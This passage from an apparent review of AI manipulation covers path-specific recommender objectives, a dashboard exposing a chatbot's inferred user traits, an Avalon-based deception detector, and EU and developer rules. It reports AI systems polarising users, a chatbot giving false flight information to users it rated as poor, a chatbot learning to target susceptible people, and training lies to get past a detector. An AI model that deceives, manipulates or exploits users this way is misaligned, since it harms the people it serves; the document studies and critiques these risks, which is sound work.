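| Recommendations | Clicks the user would make | Clicks the frozen objective counts |
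|---|---|---|
| 30 left-wing articles | 12 | 12 |
| 7 right-wing articles, then 23 left-wing ones | About 18 | About 10 |

Polarising the user now looks like a waste of seven articles, so a recommender trained this way would have no reason to do it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent will take the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but does not cause those changes in order to get what it wants. It also has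 no reason to help the person out of the water.

They then tried a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users in the simulation became more interested in whatever they were shown. All three ways of setting the default slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still changed, as they did with Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender, because users saw more of what they already liked. Even random recommendations caused some change.

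The method is therefore safe only if the user's preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended influence on them is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people hold on to them despite pressure from many directions. They also give a case where this condition fails. The content that most interests someone, given what they already believe, might happen to radicalise them, and a recommender would recommend it even with no incentive to radicalise anyone.

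A path-specific objective also doesn't stop a recommender from exploiting weaknesses people already have. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, users' tastes and their susceptibility to tricks never change, so freezing them wouldn't alter the recommender's choices. It would still offer the list of celebrity mishaps to a user who can't resist a cliffhanger. Designers could try to protect passing impulses as well as lasting preferences, but a video can only lead to a click by affecting the user's mind. If the objective excluded all such effects, the recommender would have no reason to prefer one video to another.

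Real systems raise further difficulties because designers have to observe preferences at least partly, draw a roughly correct diagram, and estimate how a person would have turned out under recommendations they never saw. Experiments alone can't provide that estimate beyond a single step, though a simulation or extra assumptions can. Someone also has to decide which parts of a person count as delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this is an ethical decision.

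### Showing people the system's picture of them

People might protect themselves better if they could see what a chatbot has concluded about them. Chen, Wu and colleagues built a display for this in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Asking the chatbot directly is less reliable, because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer.

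Chen and colleagues trained probes to identify a user's age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users for whom one of these attributes was known. To each conversation they added an unfinished remark by the chatbot, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activations at the remark's last word, much as Zhu and colleagues did to find characters' beliefs. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

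To test whether the chatbot uses this information, the researchers trained a second set of probes and used them to push its activations towards one kind of user or another. They did this for 30 questions per attribute, and GPT-4 correctly matched the two answers to the two kinds of user for 93% to 100% of them. In one example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that no direct flights were available.

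The dashboard sits beside the chat and shows the four attributes with the model's percentage confidence in each. Users can also set an attribute themselves, such as "male" to 100%, and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the user model was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. It was less accurate for women than for men (58.6% against 70.4% over all turns).

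Participants used the controls to look for bias, and nearly half found some. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, but participants also appreciated being able to see and change the guesses.

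The group was small, and 16 of the 19 were students or researchers, so the dashboard might be less useful to other people. It also covers only four demographic attributes, which have so far helped persuaders little. A display that warned people about manipulation would need to show traits like "lonely" or "easily flattered". Researchers would have to think of these traits in advance and find conversations in which they knew which users had them. Only the developer could build such a display for a closed model, and a developer that profits from its users' loneliness has little reason to.

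Seeing an accurate user model could even make people less careful. Ten participants said their trust depended on whether the chatbot's model of them was accurate, but a manipulative chatbot might also have an accurate model. The controls may therefore be more useful than the display. If someone changes "easily flattered" to "hard to flatter" and the chatbot's investment advice changes too, they learn that the advice depends on the model's rating of how easily they are flattered, which a percentage on a screen would not show.

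### Using theory of mind to detect deception

A system can also use a theory of mind to help the user by working out what someone else is trying to make them believe. *AVCORP* trains a model to do this in a version of Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties. Three of the five players are Good and two are Evil. The Evil players know who everyone is, but each Good player knows only which side they themselves are on. In each round, a team goes on a quest, and an Evil member can ruin it by secretly playing a single "fail" card. The players then discuss what happened, and one Good player, the Investigator, tries to identify the two Evil players.

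Language models wrote 5,000 utterances for 250 such games, using a list of 37 tactics that ranges from sharing evidence to gaslighting. Each round also has a record of the Investigator's reasoning, which gives the cases for each player being Good or Evil, a level of suspicion, and an account of what the player believes. For strong suspects, it adds what the player wants the Investigator to believe. In one example, a player who has just been on a failed quest deflects an accusation, and the Investigator infers that the player expects ambiguity to delay the verdict. With this reasoning, the Investigator identified both Evil players in 93% of the games. The quest results alone would have been enough in only 12 of the 250, so most of the evidence came from what the players said.

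The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. Choosing two of the four suspects at random would identify both Evil players about 17% of the time, or in roughly four of those 25 games.

| Detector | Games in which it identified both Evil players |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 |
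| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 |
| Qwen3-8B before training, same prompt | 12 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 |

The trained model leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only two games, but it is impressive that such a small model does as well as the strongest one tested. The results on 20 games between people were weaker. Every trained version named suspects more accurately over the course of these games than the untrained model. But by the end, the best version from the table identified exactly the two Evil players in only 35% of games, while the untrained model did so in 20% with the same prompt and 40% with another. Training on invented dialogue seems to have helped the detector recognize human deception, but not enough to make its final answers reliable.

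It is also unclear how much of the gain came from theory of mind. All the trained versions learned to write out the other players' beliefs, so comparing them can't separate the benefit of this from the benefit of practising on hundreds of rounds of Avalon. Training another copy on the same games with the beliefs removed from the reasoning could test this.

Detecting deception would be harder outside the game, because most people who write to an assistant are honest, whereas the Investigator knows that exactly two players are Evil. Suppose one message in a hundred is deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of honest messages. Only about 8% of flagged messages would then be deceptive, so an assistant that treated them all as attacks would mostly be insulting honest people.

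A detector can also help a deceiver. A model could learn to imitate the tactics in the dataset's dialogue, even though the dataset's reasoning always takes the Investigator's side and so contains no plans for deceiving anyone. Someone could also train a chatbot until its lies got past the detector, much as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot switched tactics when they filtered its training data.

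### What the law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. They have applied since February 2025.

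Since an effect is enough, a company can't defend itself by showing that it never aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. This avoids much of the philosophical dispute over whether manipulation needs intent. But the word "purposefully" in the first ban makes it less clear whether that ban covers a program that learned from click counts to polarise people, without any purpose its designers would recognise.

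The second ban comes closest to Gorman and Armstrong's worry about systems that know people's weaknesses, but it covers only vulnerabilities with the listed causes. A shop that used an elderly customer's confusion to sell her a worthless insurance policy could fall under it. A shop that used anchoring, which affects almost everyone, could fall only under the first ban, if either. The requirement of significant harm also excludes much everyday exploitation, such as a feed that keeps each user awake a few minutes longer.

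The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code meant to help developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and requires their developers to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation here means strategically distorting what people believe or do, when the targets are large populations or important decision-makers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises one of the code's measures as a commitment to set clear, measurable thresholds for each of these risks.

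### What the developers have promised

It is difficult to write a measurable threshold for manipulation, and the leading companies have handled this differently. Google DeepMind (2025) added one to its safety framework in September 2025. In the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company would have to make a documented case that its safeguards were adequate. The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

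The company tests for it with experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes these tests and distinguishes harmful manipulation, which exploits people's vulnerabilities, from rational persuasion, which uses facts to help them choose in their own interest. Misleading someone with true facts may fit neither description.

Google DeepMind's threshold also covers only misuse, in which a person uses a capable model to manipulate others. It would not cover a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' study, which learned from user ratings to target susceptible people. A separate section of the framework covers models that act against their developers' intentions, but its thresholds concern evading oversight and speeding up AI research, not manipulating users.

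The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a threshold for persuasion, and its highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not include persuasion among the three kinds of capability it tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

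OpenAI's reason for not tracking persuasion was that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. His objection has some force, since a model that met the old description could do severe harm almost by definition, whether or not such a model is likely.

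OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation among its four main risks, with election interference as an example. It defines three levels of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the code's request for measurable thresholds. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for propaganda campaigns, which depend on networks of accounts that no test of a single conversation would reveal. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that slowly talks a widower out of his savings, because those conversations would not look like a campaign.

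Anthropic makes a similar division. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy has no threshold for manipulation, but Anthropic says it assesses that risk under its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it published to comply with California's law on frontier AI.

| Rule or framework | What it depends on |
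|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique, with either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, and significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting a listed vulnerability, with either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, and significant harm |
| EU code of practice | The risk that a model's capabilities create on a large scale |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability, if misuse could lead to severe harm |
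| OpenAI's governance framework | Mainly misuse found after release, with no levels of capability |
| Anthropic's two frameworks | An assessment of the risk in one, and no threshold in the other |

None of these rules or thresholds limits theory of mind itself. That is probably sensible, because a limit strict enough to prevent manipulation would also rule out an assistant that can tell what someone means by "Help me file my tax return". But a test of how much a model influences people on average could miss a model that behaves well with most users and exploits the few it identifies as gullible. Developers could check for this by giving a model the same request from users who differ only in how lonely, tired or trusting they seem, and looking for changes in its advice that don't benefit those users.
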